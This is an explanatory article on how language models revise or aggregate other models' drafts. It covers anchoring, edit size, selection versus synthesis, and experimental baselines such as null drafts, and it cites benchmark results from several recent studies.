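# When a stronger language model revises another model's draft: anchoring, light editing, and methods that make it answer independently first

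## How models revise one another's drafts, and what anchoring means

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write more of it. Many systems now have one model draft an answer, a report or a program, and a second model, the reviser, turn that draft into the version that reaches the user. The reviser is often the stronger model. It can fix the draft's mistakes, but it can also keep them, including mistakes it would not have made on its own. Most of the careful measurement of how often that happens dates from 2025 and 2026.

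### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a reviser improves a single draft. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, a man writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the pupil must calculate how many pages he writes in a year. The right answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. *JuDi* (2026) records a draft model's wrong answer of 312, which results from omitting one factor of 2. A reviser should restore the factor, but it could instead improve the wording and layout and still return 312. Commercial products use the same arrangement on longer texts. Microsoft's support page for Researcher, a tool that writes research reports inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, describes a mode named Critique in which GPT generates the report and Claude then gives it a second pass.

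An aggregator reads drafts from several models, called proposers, and produces one answer. If three proposers answered the letter problem with 312, 624 and 312, the aggregator could return one of the drafts unchanged, which is selection, or write a new solution from parts of all three, which is synthesis. A majority vote would give the wrong answer, 312. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes an early aggregator design. In one of its cases, the aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, favored its own earlier content but included key points from two other models. To discourage copying, the aggregator's instruction, as adapted in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), states that some responses may be wrong and that the new one "should not simply replicate the given answers." Perplexity, an AI search company, offers an aggregator in a product called Model Council. According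 to the trade outlet CIOL, Model Council sends a question to three models at once, and a separate model writes a single answer that also marks where the three disagree.

A judge model reads an answer and accepts or rejects it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, named Chad as the country with a plain green flag. The right answer was Libya, whose flag was once plain green. The judge, the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B, accepted Chad and asserted that its flag "is indeed a single solid green rectangle." It reversed the verdict after a web search. A reviser makes the same choice when it decides whether to keep a draft's answer.

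One reason to have one model draft and another revise is cost. A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, and correcting a text looks like less work than composing it. But the saving is not assured. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, point out that when the second model's gains come from solving the problem afresh, sending the question straight to that model may be enough. Designers also want one model to search and compose and another to criticize. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog, gauravanand (2026) presents Critique as a separation of generation from evaluation.

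People also use a second model in the hope that it will catch what the first one missed. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common assumption that the handoff provides a cross-check with no downside, because a correct draft helps the second model, which can still fall back on its own evidence if the draft is wrong. There is some evidence for this design. The paper notes that AFlow, a program that automatically searches for good arrangements of models, settled on a draft followed by a review on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

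### Anchoring

A reviser may not be able to fall back on its own evidence, as that assumption requires. The usual name for this problem is anchoring, a term from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically by too little, so different starting points give different estimates, each biased toward its start. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They first asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

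A draft usually carries some information, unlike a number from a wheel, so another experiment in the same article is a closer comparison. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The group that saw the numbers in rising order gave a median estimate of 512, and the group that saw them in falling order gave 2,250; the true product is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few terms and extrapolate from there. The partial product is real evidence about the answer, but people still stayed too close to it.

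*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) found that irrelevant numbers have a similar effect on language models. For revision, anchoring needs a wider definition that covers any value or answer already seen that influences a later judgment more than the evidence for it justifies. Gong and colleagues give an example in which a draft has this effect. They gave DeepSeek-v3.2 passages about two football clubs and asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The passages list a league win on 20 March 2005 and a cup win on 1 December 2010. Without a draft, the model found both dates and chose the later one. With a draft that gave the 2005 date, it quoted the league win, left out the cup win and answered 2005.

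Anchoring can look much like sycophancy, which is a model's deference to what a user believes or prefers, or conformity, which is its drift toward the majority view among peers. A model revising a single unsigned draft has no user opinion or majority to follow. The revision prompts of Ning and colleagues, for instance, never reveal which model wrote the draft. Gong and colleagues tested deference to the source directly by relabeling a teammate's message as unverified tool output or removing the attribution. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage, neither change detectably affected the rate at which right answers turned wrong. Gong and colleagues leave open whether drafts and majorities influence a model through the same mechanism.

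It is harder to distinguish anchoring from the sensible use of a good draft. Suppose that a reviser working alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, that the drafts are right on 90, that the two models' errors are unrelated, and that the reviser cannot tell good drafts from bad ones. Its best policy is to accept every draft, which gains it 36 right answers and loses 6 that it would have had alone. Those six losses look exactly like anchoring, even though they result from a sound policy.

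A model with a sound policy for using drafts should not become less accurate overall when it sees them. Gong and colleagues base this on value-of-information theory, which holds that an extra signal cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. If a model's accuracy over many questions falls when it sees drafts, it has used something in them that it should have ignored. The football question points to anchoring for a different reason, which is that the passages given to the model were enough to settle the answer, whatever the draft contained.

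### Two opposite errors

A reviser can keep what is wrong in a draft or change what is right, and crude rules against one error make the other more likely. A reviser that returns every draft unchanged never spoils a right answer, but it also corrects no mistakes. Ignoring every draft avoids inheriting errors but discards right answers that the reviser could not have found itself.

Anchoring produces the first error, but the second, overwriting right answers, can also lower accuracy. *Draft-KV* (2026), a paper on ways of passing information between models, counted how often a receiving model departed from a draft and in which direction. In two comparisons, receivers that read the drafts as text overwrote so many right answers that they scored below the drafts, by 3.58 and 1.28 percentage points.

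Judges err in the same two directions, accepting wrong answers (false positives) or rejecting right ones (false negatives). *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that roughly 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, were false positives. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) traced false positives in one small judge, Qwen3-4B, to anchoring. The model made almost none once it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's.

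The size of an edit is not a reliable sign of anchoring. A good draft needs only a light edit, and a heavy edit can leave the decisive mistake in place. In the letter problem, a reviser could rewrite every sentence and still keep the wrong answer, 312, or could fix it by adding the missing factor and changing one number.

Gong and colleagues showed that changing a few words in a message can lead a model to abandon a right answer. They took messages with right answers and replaced only the final answer line and at most one sentence that stated the conclusion. The two versions of a message shared about 97% of their words on average. Of 48 multi-step questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly from the evidence alone, it answered 12 incorrectly when given the altered message. Edit size is worth measuring to describe what revisers do, but judging a revision requires other information, including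 the right answer to the question.

### The independent baseline

To judge whether a draft helped or harmed, one has to compare the revised answer with the model's independent baseline, which is the answer the same model gives to the same question without the draft. Earlier work, as Ning and colleagues observe, has mostly measured how much the revised answer improves on the draft, which makes any strong reviser look good.

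In their own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o-mini's drafts were right on 33.3% of the questions. Gemini Flash revised them and reached 87.4%, a gain of 54.1 points, but it scored 89.9% on its own. Revision therefore scored 2.5 points lower than answering alone, a difference of five questions, which is too few to prove that the drafts did harm. Gemini Flash's own ability is enough to explain the whole 54.1-point gain.

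The baseline also distinguishes anchoring from a lack of knowledge. Qwen3-14B may have accepted Chad because the name was in the draft, or because it would have given that answer itself. Only its answer to the question without the draft could show which. Hiding the draft will not fix an error that the reviser would have made anyway.

Even with a baseline, total accuracy is a coarse measure because answers gained and answers lost cancel out. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts cases by which model was right before the receiver saw the other model's answer. When the receiver was wrong alone and the other model was right, the correction rate is the share of cases in which the receiver ends up right. When the receiver was right alone and the other model was wrong, the preservation rate is the share in which it stays right. A reviser with a low correction rate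 turns down good drafts, and one with a low preservation rate gives up right answers for bad drafts. A receiver that always copies scores 100% on correction and 0% on preservation, while one that never changes its answer scores the reverse, so both average 50%.

The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-4B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column is the average of the two rates, which is also the receiver's accuracy on these cases.

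| What the receiver saw | Correction rate | Preservation rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message, only a second chance to answer | 6.90% | 98.28% | 52.59% |
| The other model's answer | 38.79% | 80.17% | 59.48% |
| The other model's answer and reasoning | 80.17% | 42.24% | 61.21% |

The last two rows differ by less than two points in accuracy, even though the receiver mostly kept its own answer in one and mostly followed the message in the other. The first row is a control for effort. A model that gets a second chance to think will fix some of its errors without any message, about 7% here, so only corrections beyond that can count as the effect of a message. A fair baseline gives the model as much room to think as it had during the revision.

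Li and colleagues' receivers wrote an answer before any message arrived, unlike a reviser that starts from a draft. Gong and colleagues' setup is closer to that reviser's situation. They run the same model on the same question and evidence, either showing the message or replacing it with a neutral placeholder. Because one run is weak evidence of what a model can do alone, they count a question as solvable without the message only if the model gets it right in at least two of three separate runs.

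## How much revisers and aggregators change the drafts they read

### Light editing by design

Some revisers change little by design. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks a model's text against the web and corrects it where the two disagree. PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions that cover the claims in a passage, and a search engine finds evidence on each. PaLM then decides whether the evidence and the passage imply different answers. If they do, it identifies the span that needs changing and rewrites the passage with as few alterations as it can. The system discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

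To measure how much of a draft survives, Gao and colleagues used Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Their preservation score is

preservation = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the original), with a floor of zero.

In one passage, about an Indian pay commission, the system changed the date of a report from 2016 to 2015. This edit changed one character out of about 130, so the system kept more than 99% of the text, as measured by edit distance. Across three sets of 150 passages, the average was between 80% and 90%. Two older systems that also looked up evidence and revised, EFEC and LaMDA, kept only 25–46%.

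Heavier editing sometimes gave better-supported text. On PaLM's answers to factual questions, human raters found 35.4% of sentences fully supported before revision, 43.4% after RARR's edits and 48.3% after EFEC's, although EFEC often shrank a whole passage to one sentence. But small edits can also be enough to remove errors. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of these passages by hand until they judged every claim supported, the edited passages had a preservation score of 88%, about the same as RARR's. They suspect that better evidence searches would make up much of RARR's shortfall in support.

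A light edit can also make a text contradict itself. One draft reasoned that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. After finding evidence that he has four, the system corrected the number but still concluded that he needs only one hand to count to five.

Some aggregators work under similar rules. Under the aggregator prompt in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), the model has to combine, edit and reorganize what the drafts contain without adding outside facts. If the drafts disagree and their contents don't resolve the disagreement, the model must drop the claim or mark it as uncertain. An aggregator that follows this prompt cannot supply a fact that every proposer missed, even if it could have produced that fact when answering alone.

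### Edit size without a limit

Few studies directly measure how much a stronger model changes a weaker model's draft without being told to edit lightly, though the tools to do so exist. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) uses word edit distance, which counts added, removed and replaced words, as Levenshtein distance does for characters. In the letter problem, replacing 312 with 624 in the final answer is a distance of 1. But the models in that study were told to make minimal edits, so the results do not show what they would have done by default.

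The evidence from small models suggests that they edit heavily. *Reviser* (2026) compares models trained to write only the words that change with models that rewrite the whole text. Three general-purpose models without special training rewrote almost every input. On CoEdIT, a set of editing tasks, they scored 13 to 21 points below the larger of the trained editing models on SARI, a measure that gives credit for both keeping the right words and changing the right ones. Models trained to rewrite the whole text had a similar problem when the task was to remove bias from a sentence. They scored 49.0 and 57.2, whereas returning the input unchanged would have scored 69.1. The trained models have 100 to 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the revisers in commercial products, so they may be a poor guide to how those revisers behave.

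In *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), five models answered a prompt, criticized one another's answers and then revised their own. Claude-4.5-Sonnet compared Qwen-Max's first and revised answers to 805 prompts and found a corrected error in 46 cases, a distinct gain in quality in another 107, and neither in the remaining four-fifths. This is only indirect evidence of how much the answers changed, because Claude was looking for improvement, and the wording may have changed a great deal even where it found none.

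### How Mixture-of-Agents combines drafts

An aggregator has to decide whose material to keep as well as how much of it. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* arranges models in layers. In the standard version, six open models first answer the user's prompt without seeing one another's answers. Six models in the second layer then each receive the prompt, all six answers, and an instruction to synthesize them critically, and each writes a new answer. In the third layer, a single model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the new answers and writes the final one. The models need no extra training.

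This arrangement scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o alone. On the benchmark's 805 instructions, a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the score is corrected for length. In a two-layer version, the score rose from 47.8% with one draft to 56.7% with six drafts from the same model and 61.3% with six from different models.

Qwen1.5-110B-Chat did much worse when it had to pick one of the six answers than when it wrote a new one, so in writing it did more than copy its favorite. Its answers also shared more word sequences with the drafts that the GPT-4 judge preferred. This overlap indicates which drafts the aggregator used most, but not how much of its answer came from them.

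### Copying and convergence in mixed teams

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) measured copying more directly in *The Interaction Tax*. They used 11 tasks on which a program can score any solution, such as packing circles into a square, finding a short route through 50 or 100 cities, and designing a drug-like molecule. They tested models from three families (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in ten configurations with equal budgets, from a single model answering once to several kinds of team. In their version of Mixture-of-Agents, three proposers worked separately, and an aggregator then received all three solutions and could combine them.

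The aggregator seldom improved on the best proposal. On five of the seven tasks with classified results, it copied that proposal at least 80% of the time. On two of those five, the 100-city route and a problem about polynomials, it copied every time. Circle packing was the exception, with an improvement in 60% of runs. On the seventh task, difference bases, which asks for a set of numbers whose differences cover a given range, the aggregator copied the best proposal in 43% of runs and produced something worse in 50%.

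This copying may not be anchoring, because the aggregator was given each proposal's score. In one molecule run the three scores were 0.828, 0.685 and 0.547, and the aggregator kept the molecule that scored 0.828, which is sensible if it couldn't produce a better one. In a separate experiment of 120 runs on three tasks, Ann and colleagues found no detectable difference in quality between the aggregator's synthesis and the highest-scoring proposal. The measured difference was −0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.111 to +0.094.

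Ann and colleagues' main claim is that models lose the variety that makes a mixed team useful when they read one another's complete solutions. They cite a fall in the mean distance between solutions from 0.315 to 0.229. In their breakdown, however, the first figure is for Mixture-of-Agents without the aggregator's synthesis, and the second is for the same system with it. For debate, in which two agents criticize each other's solutions before the solutions are merged, the mean distance was 0.312, the same as for repeated attempts by one model.

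Their step-by-step figures support the claim better. On difference bases, successive solutions in mixed-model debates were 0.956 apart at first, where 1 means they share no numbers, and 0.479 apart after the models exchanged full solutions. The mean score worsened from 72 to 274 at that step (lower is better). In same-model debates, the distance fell only from 0.950 to 0.891, and the score improved from 132 to 66.

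The same figures include a rare measurement of one model revising another's work. In a chain where GPT-4o revised Claude's solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős and Gemini then revised GPT-4o's, successive solutions were on average only 0.128 and 0.199 apart on a different scale, cosine distance. Distances this small don't always mean light editing. In one of these runs, GPT-4o replaced Claude's structured function with a constant, which is a complete change of approach.

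To measure whether interaction helps, Ann and colleagues first convert each raw score *s* to a common scale:

Q = (s − b) ÷ (r − b), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where *b* is the score of a trivial solution and *r* is the best known result. The interaction gain is then the Q of the interacting team minus the Q of the same models working independently. A gain of 0.05 means that interaction covered a further 5% of the distance from the trivial solution to the best known one. The table gives averages over eight tasks.

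| Configuration | Same-model team | Mixed-model team |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each model revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| MAgICoRe: one model solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate: two models exchange criticism, then a merger | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Planner: one model divides the work among others | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Mixture-of-Agents: separate proposals, then a merger | +0.012 | +0.016 |

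Mixed teams gained from interaction only in Mixture-of-Agents, where the proposers never saw one another's work. But the gain is tiny, there were only five runs per task, and the losses come from very few tasks. Excluding the Erdős problem brings MAgICoRe's average very close to zero for both kinds of team, and excluding circle packing nearly eliminates the loss for mixed-model debate.

The benefit of mixing models is just as fragile. It was +0.188 in the 120-run experiment but +0.014 without the Erdős problem. On that problem, GPT-4o returned the same constant function every time and scored 0.710, while Claude and Gemini averaged below 0.15, so most of the benefit came from including GPT-4o. No configuration beat the best single-model method on average.

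Interaction did help mixed teams when the error was easy to find. In a knapsack problem, where the usual fault is a bag that exceeds its weight limit, mixed-model debate produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for same-model debate. When the fault was a hidden pattern among many numbers, mixed teams succeeded in 0 of 10 runs and same-model teams in 6 of 10. Ann and colleagues therefore recommend that models propose solutions independently, that a program rank the results, and that models criticize and revise only where a program can identify the fault.

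### Selection against synthesis

Ann and colleagues found that choosing the best proposal and writing a new one worked equally well. Other studies have found large differences, but they disagree about which is better.

In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) found that selecting the best of three models' answers scored much higher than synthesizing them. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks in seven categories, from coding to ethics. In one condition, a panel of three judge models picked the best answer. In another, Claude Sonnet read all three and wrote a synthesis in a single round. The judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. Selection scored 0.810 and synthesis 0.179, and selection did better on every task.

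The judges who chose the winning answers also scored them, which favors selection. When two independent judges repeated the scoring, selection fell to 0.611 and synthesis rose to 0.312. Selection still scored higher, but by less than half the original margin.

Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let *M* be the average quality of a team's drafts, *O* the expected quality of its best draft, and *s* the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the result is then

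Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M.

A mixed team beats a single strong model of quality *μ* when the selector's skill, *s*, exceeds (μ − M) ÷ (O − M), where *M* is the average quality of the drafts and *O* is the average quality of the best draft. If the drafts average 60 points, the best one averages 80 and the single model scores 72, the selector needs a skill above 0.6. A synthesizer is assumed to have a skill of about zero because it blends good drafts with bad ones. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that this is why *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), which used synthesis, got better results from several drafts by one strong model than from drafts by a mix of models. The poor score for synthesis is consistent with this assumption but doesn't show that blending was the cause.

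In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that an aggregator did much better on deep research, which calls for a long report, when it could write a new answer than when it had to return one run's answer unchanged. They ran the same model eight times on each question and kept a full record of every run, including its searches and the pages it read. Their aggregator, AggAgent, can look up the final answers, search the records and read parts of them before it answers. On search questions with short answers, the variant that returned one run's answer was competitive. Lee and colleagues reason that a short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, while the good parts of research reports are spread over several drafts.

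The results on the two deep research tests, HealthBench-Hard (medical questions) and ResearchRubrics, also show what the records added. The second results column is for the answer from the run with the model's highest reported confidence.

| Test and model | One run | Most confident run | Synthesis from final answers | Synthesis with full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, GLM-4.7-Flash | 8.67 | 9.91 | 15.72 | 27.99 |
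| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3.5-122B | 12.87 | 13.01 | 26.30 | 28.06 |
| HealthBench-Hard, MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.67 | 8.79 | 21.84 | 24.46 |
| ResearchRubrics, GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.47 | 37.70 | 36.84 | 45.31 |
| ResearchRubrics, Qwen3.5-122B | 40.50 | 42.37 | 42.10 | 49.36 |
| ResearchRubrics, MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.97 | 39.00 | 44.00 | 45.42 |

On the medical questions, merging the final answers alone beat selecting by confidence. On ResearchRubrics, most of the gain came from access to the records, and merging the final answers alone beat selecting by confidence only with MiniMax-M2.5. Confidence is a weak basis for selection because it had almost no correlation with quality on either test.

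The type of task probably doesn't explain by itself why the two studies disagree. Maryanskyy and colleagues' tasks included policy analysis, summaries and fiction, which have no single right answer, and selection did better on those too.

The aggregator's strength relative to the proposers fits the results better. Claude Sonnet, which did the synthesis, belongs to a lower tier than Claude Opus, so synthesis replaced the strongest models' text with a weaker model's, while selection returned the strong model's text intact. In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, the same model wrote and aggregated the drafts. In the Mixture-of-Agents comparison, where synthesis also won, one of the stronger of the six proposers did both the selection and the synthesis. Lee and colleagues also found that scores generally rose when the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 merged GLM-4.7-Flash's runs.

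Scoring may also matter. Lee and colleagues graded reports against lists of required points, so a merged report scores higher if it covers more of them, whereas Maryanskyy and colleagues' judges chose between two whole answers. None of these studies compared selection with synthesis across aggregators of different strengths while keeping the tasks, drafts and scoring fixed, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

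Unlike selection, synthesis can be right when all the drafts are wrong because, as *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) points out, its output can differ from every input. Lee and colleagues describe such cases. When AggAgent used MiniMax-M2.5 to merge GLM-4.7-Flash's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, it answered more questions correctly than there were questions with at least one correct run.

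Elsewhere, it is uncommon for an aggregator to be right when every draft is wrong. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), this happened on about 1% of questions. The aggregator was free to give any answer, but it departed from the majority answer on only 5–7% of questions.

The same freedom to write a new answer can also make the result worse. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that a model with this freedom tended to solve the problem again and give a new answer, often a wrong one. The paper's system therefore makes the aggregator choose an existing attempt by number.

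### Strong models that aggregate poorly

Early Mixture-of-Agents results give reason to doubt that the model that scores highest alone is the best aggregator. The table shows four models' AlpacaEval 2.0 scores alone and as aggregators of drafts from the same six models.

| Model | Alone | As aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6% | 59.3% |
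| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 45.0% |

WizardLM scored highest of the four models on its own, but it barely improved when it read the drafts, and both Qwen models overtook it. It was more useful as a proposer, writing drafts for another model to use. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 63.8% when it worked from WizardLM's drafts.

Wen and colleagues found a similar mismatch among newer models. With the same five models supplying the drafts, their system scored 91.15% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when Claude-4.5-Sonnet merged them and 78.33% when Gemini-2.5-Pro did. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the weakest aggregator, though they describe it as a strong model on its own.

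When the five models worked alone, Gemini-2.5-Pro had the second-highest raw win rate (83.02%) but ranked fourth after the correction for length (65.74%). Claude-4.5-Sonnet ranked first on the corrected measure, which Wen and colleagues also used to compare aggregators. This makes it less surprising that Gemini was the weakest aggregator, but the corrected scores don't predict the whole order, since Qwen-Max scored slightly lower than Gemini alone and was still a better aggregator. Wen and colleagues suggest that merging drafts requires separate skills, such as reasoning over long inputs and resolving conflicts between sources, but they did not test those skills separately. Gemini still produced better answers from the drafts than it had written alone.

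## Separating what the draft adds from what the second model can do alone

Comparing a revision with the reviser's independent baseline does not fully isolate the effect of the draft, because the revision prompt also adds an instruction to look for errors. That instruction can change how carefully the model works and how it lays out its answer. Ning and colleagues therefore added a second control, a null draft, which has the form of a draft but contains nothing about the task.

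### Four conditions

They measured accuracy on the same questions in four conditions:

- **x1:** the first model answers the question, and its answer becomes the draft.
- **x2:** the reviser reads the question and the draft, looks for errors and gives its own best answer.
- **x3:** the reviser answers the question directly, with the same prompt that the first model had.
- **x4:** the reviser gets the same review prompt as in x2, with a null draft in place of the real one.

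For multiple-choice questions, the null draft has the same three-line format as a real answer, with two reasons and a letter. The first reason is that the answer "does not address the current question". The letter comes from a fixed calculation on the question's text, so it does not indicate the correct answer. For programming problems, the null draft is a Python stub that runs but does nothing, with a comment that it is unrelated to the task. If the problem requires a function with a particular name, the stub uses that name. Ning and colleagues decided against using a real answer to another question because it might contain something useful.

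The gain from revision then splits into three parts:

x2 − x1 = (x3 − x1) + (x4 − x3) + (x2 − x4).

The equation always holds, because x3 and x4 cancel out. The first term, re-solving, is the gain from giving the question to the reviser instead of the first model. The second, scaffold, is the effect of the review prompt and a draft-shaped placeholder. The third, content, is the effect of what the real draft contains. If the content term is negative, the reviser did better with the placeholder than with the real draft.

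LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,054 competitive programming problems, gives a striking example. GPT-4o-mini's drafts solved 28.5% of the problems, and Gemini Flash's revisions solved 78.1%, a gain of 49.6 points. Gemini Flash solved 43.1% when it answered directly, so re-solving contributed 14.6 points. With null drafts it solved 86.0%, so the scaffold contributed another 42.9. The real drafts then cost 7.9 points:

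14.6 + 42.9 − 7.9 = 49.6.

Gemini Flash therefore solved 83 more problems with an empty stub than with GPT-4o-mini's programs.

The table gives results for both pairs of models on three tests. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Ning and colleagues used 451 of them. The first four number columns are percentages, and the last three are percentage points.

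| Test | Draft model → reviser | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
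| HLE | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

### Multiple-choice questions

On the two multiple-choice tests, re-solving accounts for most of the gain, and none of the four content effects is statistically significant.

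Whether seeing the draft helps the reviser depends on the pair of models. GPT-5-mini did slightly better when it revised than when it answered directly, by 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.7 on HLE. Gemini Flash did worse when it revised, on both GPQA Diamond and HLE (by 4.2 points on HLE), which favors sending it the question without a draft. Even the largest of these differences, Gemini Flash's on HLE, falls just short of significance, with 33 questions it got right only when revising and 52 only when answering directly. The two revisers may differ because of the quality of the drafts they received. Gemini Flash Lite, which drafted for GPT-5-mini, was not far below it on either test, whereas GPT-4o-mini, which drafted for Gemini Flash, was 56.6 points below it on GPQA Diamond and 30.4 on HLE.

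A content effect near zero could result from many gains and losses that cancel out. On HLE, replacing the null draft with a real one switched 77 of Gemini Flash's answers between right and wrong. But adding a null draft where there had been no draft switched 74, even though null drafts contain no information about the question. Ning and colleagues ran each condition once, at the providers' default settings, under which a model's answer can vary from run to run. Most of the 77 changes may therefore be due to chance.

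The tests are also too small to rule out modest effects. GPT-5-mini got 16 GPQA questions right only with the real draft and 7 only with the null draft. The difference is the 4.5-point gain in the table, and a test with more questions might have confirmed it.

### Programming problems

Real drafts hurt performance on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini solved 43 problems only with the real draft and 76 only with the null draft, while Gemini Flash solved 44 and 127. Both differences are significant, but GPT-5-mini's is a modest 33 problems, and two separate runs of that model with the same direct prompt differed by 17.

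The drafts' content hurt GPT-5-mini more on harder problems. The content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones, a loss of 2, 13 and 18 problems. Gemini Flash Lite's drafts also got worse, from 69.3% correct on easy problems to 37.1% on hard ones, so GPT-5-mini received more incorrect programs on the problems it had more trouble solving itself.

Ning and colleagues ran the programs on only the benchmark's public test cases. Some programs that passed might fail the hidden tests, so the scores may be too high in all four conditions.

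### A fair baseline for code

On code, both revisers scored far higher with real drafts than when answering directly (by 22.8 and 35.0 points), but they scored higher still with empty stubs. The programs in the drafts therefore can't explain the gain. More likely, the direct-answer score (x3) understates what the revisers can do alone.

The results on individual problems show the same pattern. Answering directly, Gemini Flash failed 104 of the 300 problems that GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, had solved. With null drafts it solved 103 of those 104. GPT-5-mini failed 214 of the 533 problems that Gemini Flash Lite had solved, but solved 202 of them with null drafts. Even on easy problems, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 74.8% to 94.7% with a null draft. The models could evidently solve these problems, but something about the direct prompt kept them from returning a program that passed.

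Ning and colleagues suggest that a stub turns the task into repairing a submission, so the model completes the surrounding code and handles input and output properly. To test whether the function name in the stub was responsible, they replaced the stub with a fully generic one. Scores hardly changed, falling from 87.0% to 86.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 86.0% to 85.1% for Gemini Flash.

That check does not separate the effect of the stub from the effect of the prompt's wording. Both prompts asked for code without explanation, but the direct prompt told the model to solve the problem, while the review prompt told it to look carefully for errors and produce a corrected version. No condition used the review wording without a stub, or the direct wording with one. The benefit also varied widely between models. When the weaker models acted as revisers, null drafts raised Gemini Flash Lite's score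 by 9.2 points but lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 1.7. If a stub supplied structure that models need, GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four at programming, should have gained too.

On code, then, x4 is the fairer independent baseline because it gives the model the same instructions as the revision but no information from the draft. By that measure, Gemini Flash solved 86.0% of the problems by itself, 57.5 points more than GPT-4o-mini, and reading GPT-4o-mini's programs lowered its score by 7.9 points.

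A study with better-matched prompts supports this reading. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) tested 48 pairs of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and code. For code, both the direct and review prompts required one complete, self-contained Python program. Across 12 pairs and 832 programming tasks, the stronger model scored 3.5 points lower when it revised the weaker model's program than when it wrote its own (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.6). With these prompts, revision no longer has its large advantage over direct answers, and the 3.5-point loss is close to Ning and colleagues' content effects of −3.1 and −7.9, although the models and problems differ.

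Zhang and Shrestha also used a control that replaced the other model's draft with the reviser's own earlier answer, rather than with a null draft. On 1,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B got 783 right alone, 788 after reviewing its own answers and 743 after reviewing those of Ministral-8B, a weaker model. The review prompt by itself did no harm in this test, so the loss of 40 correct answers came from seeing Ministral-8B's answers. They acknowledge that a model may be unusually willing to keep its own text, but that would not explain why another model's text lowers its score.

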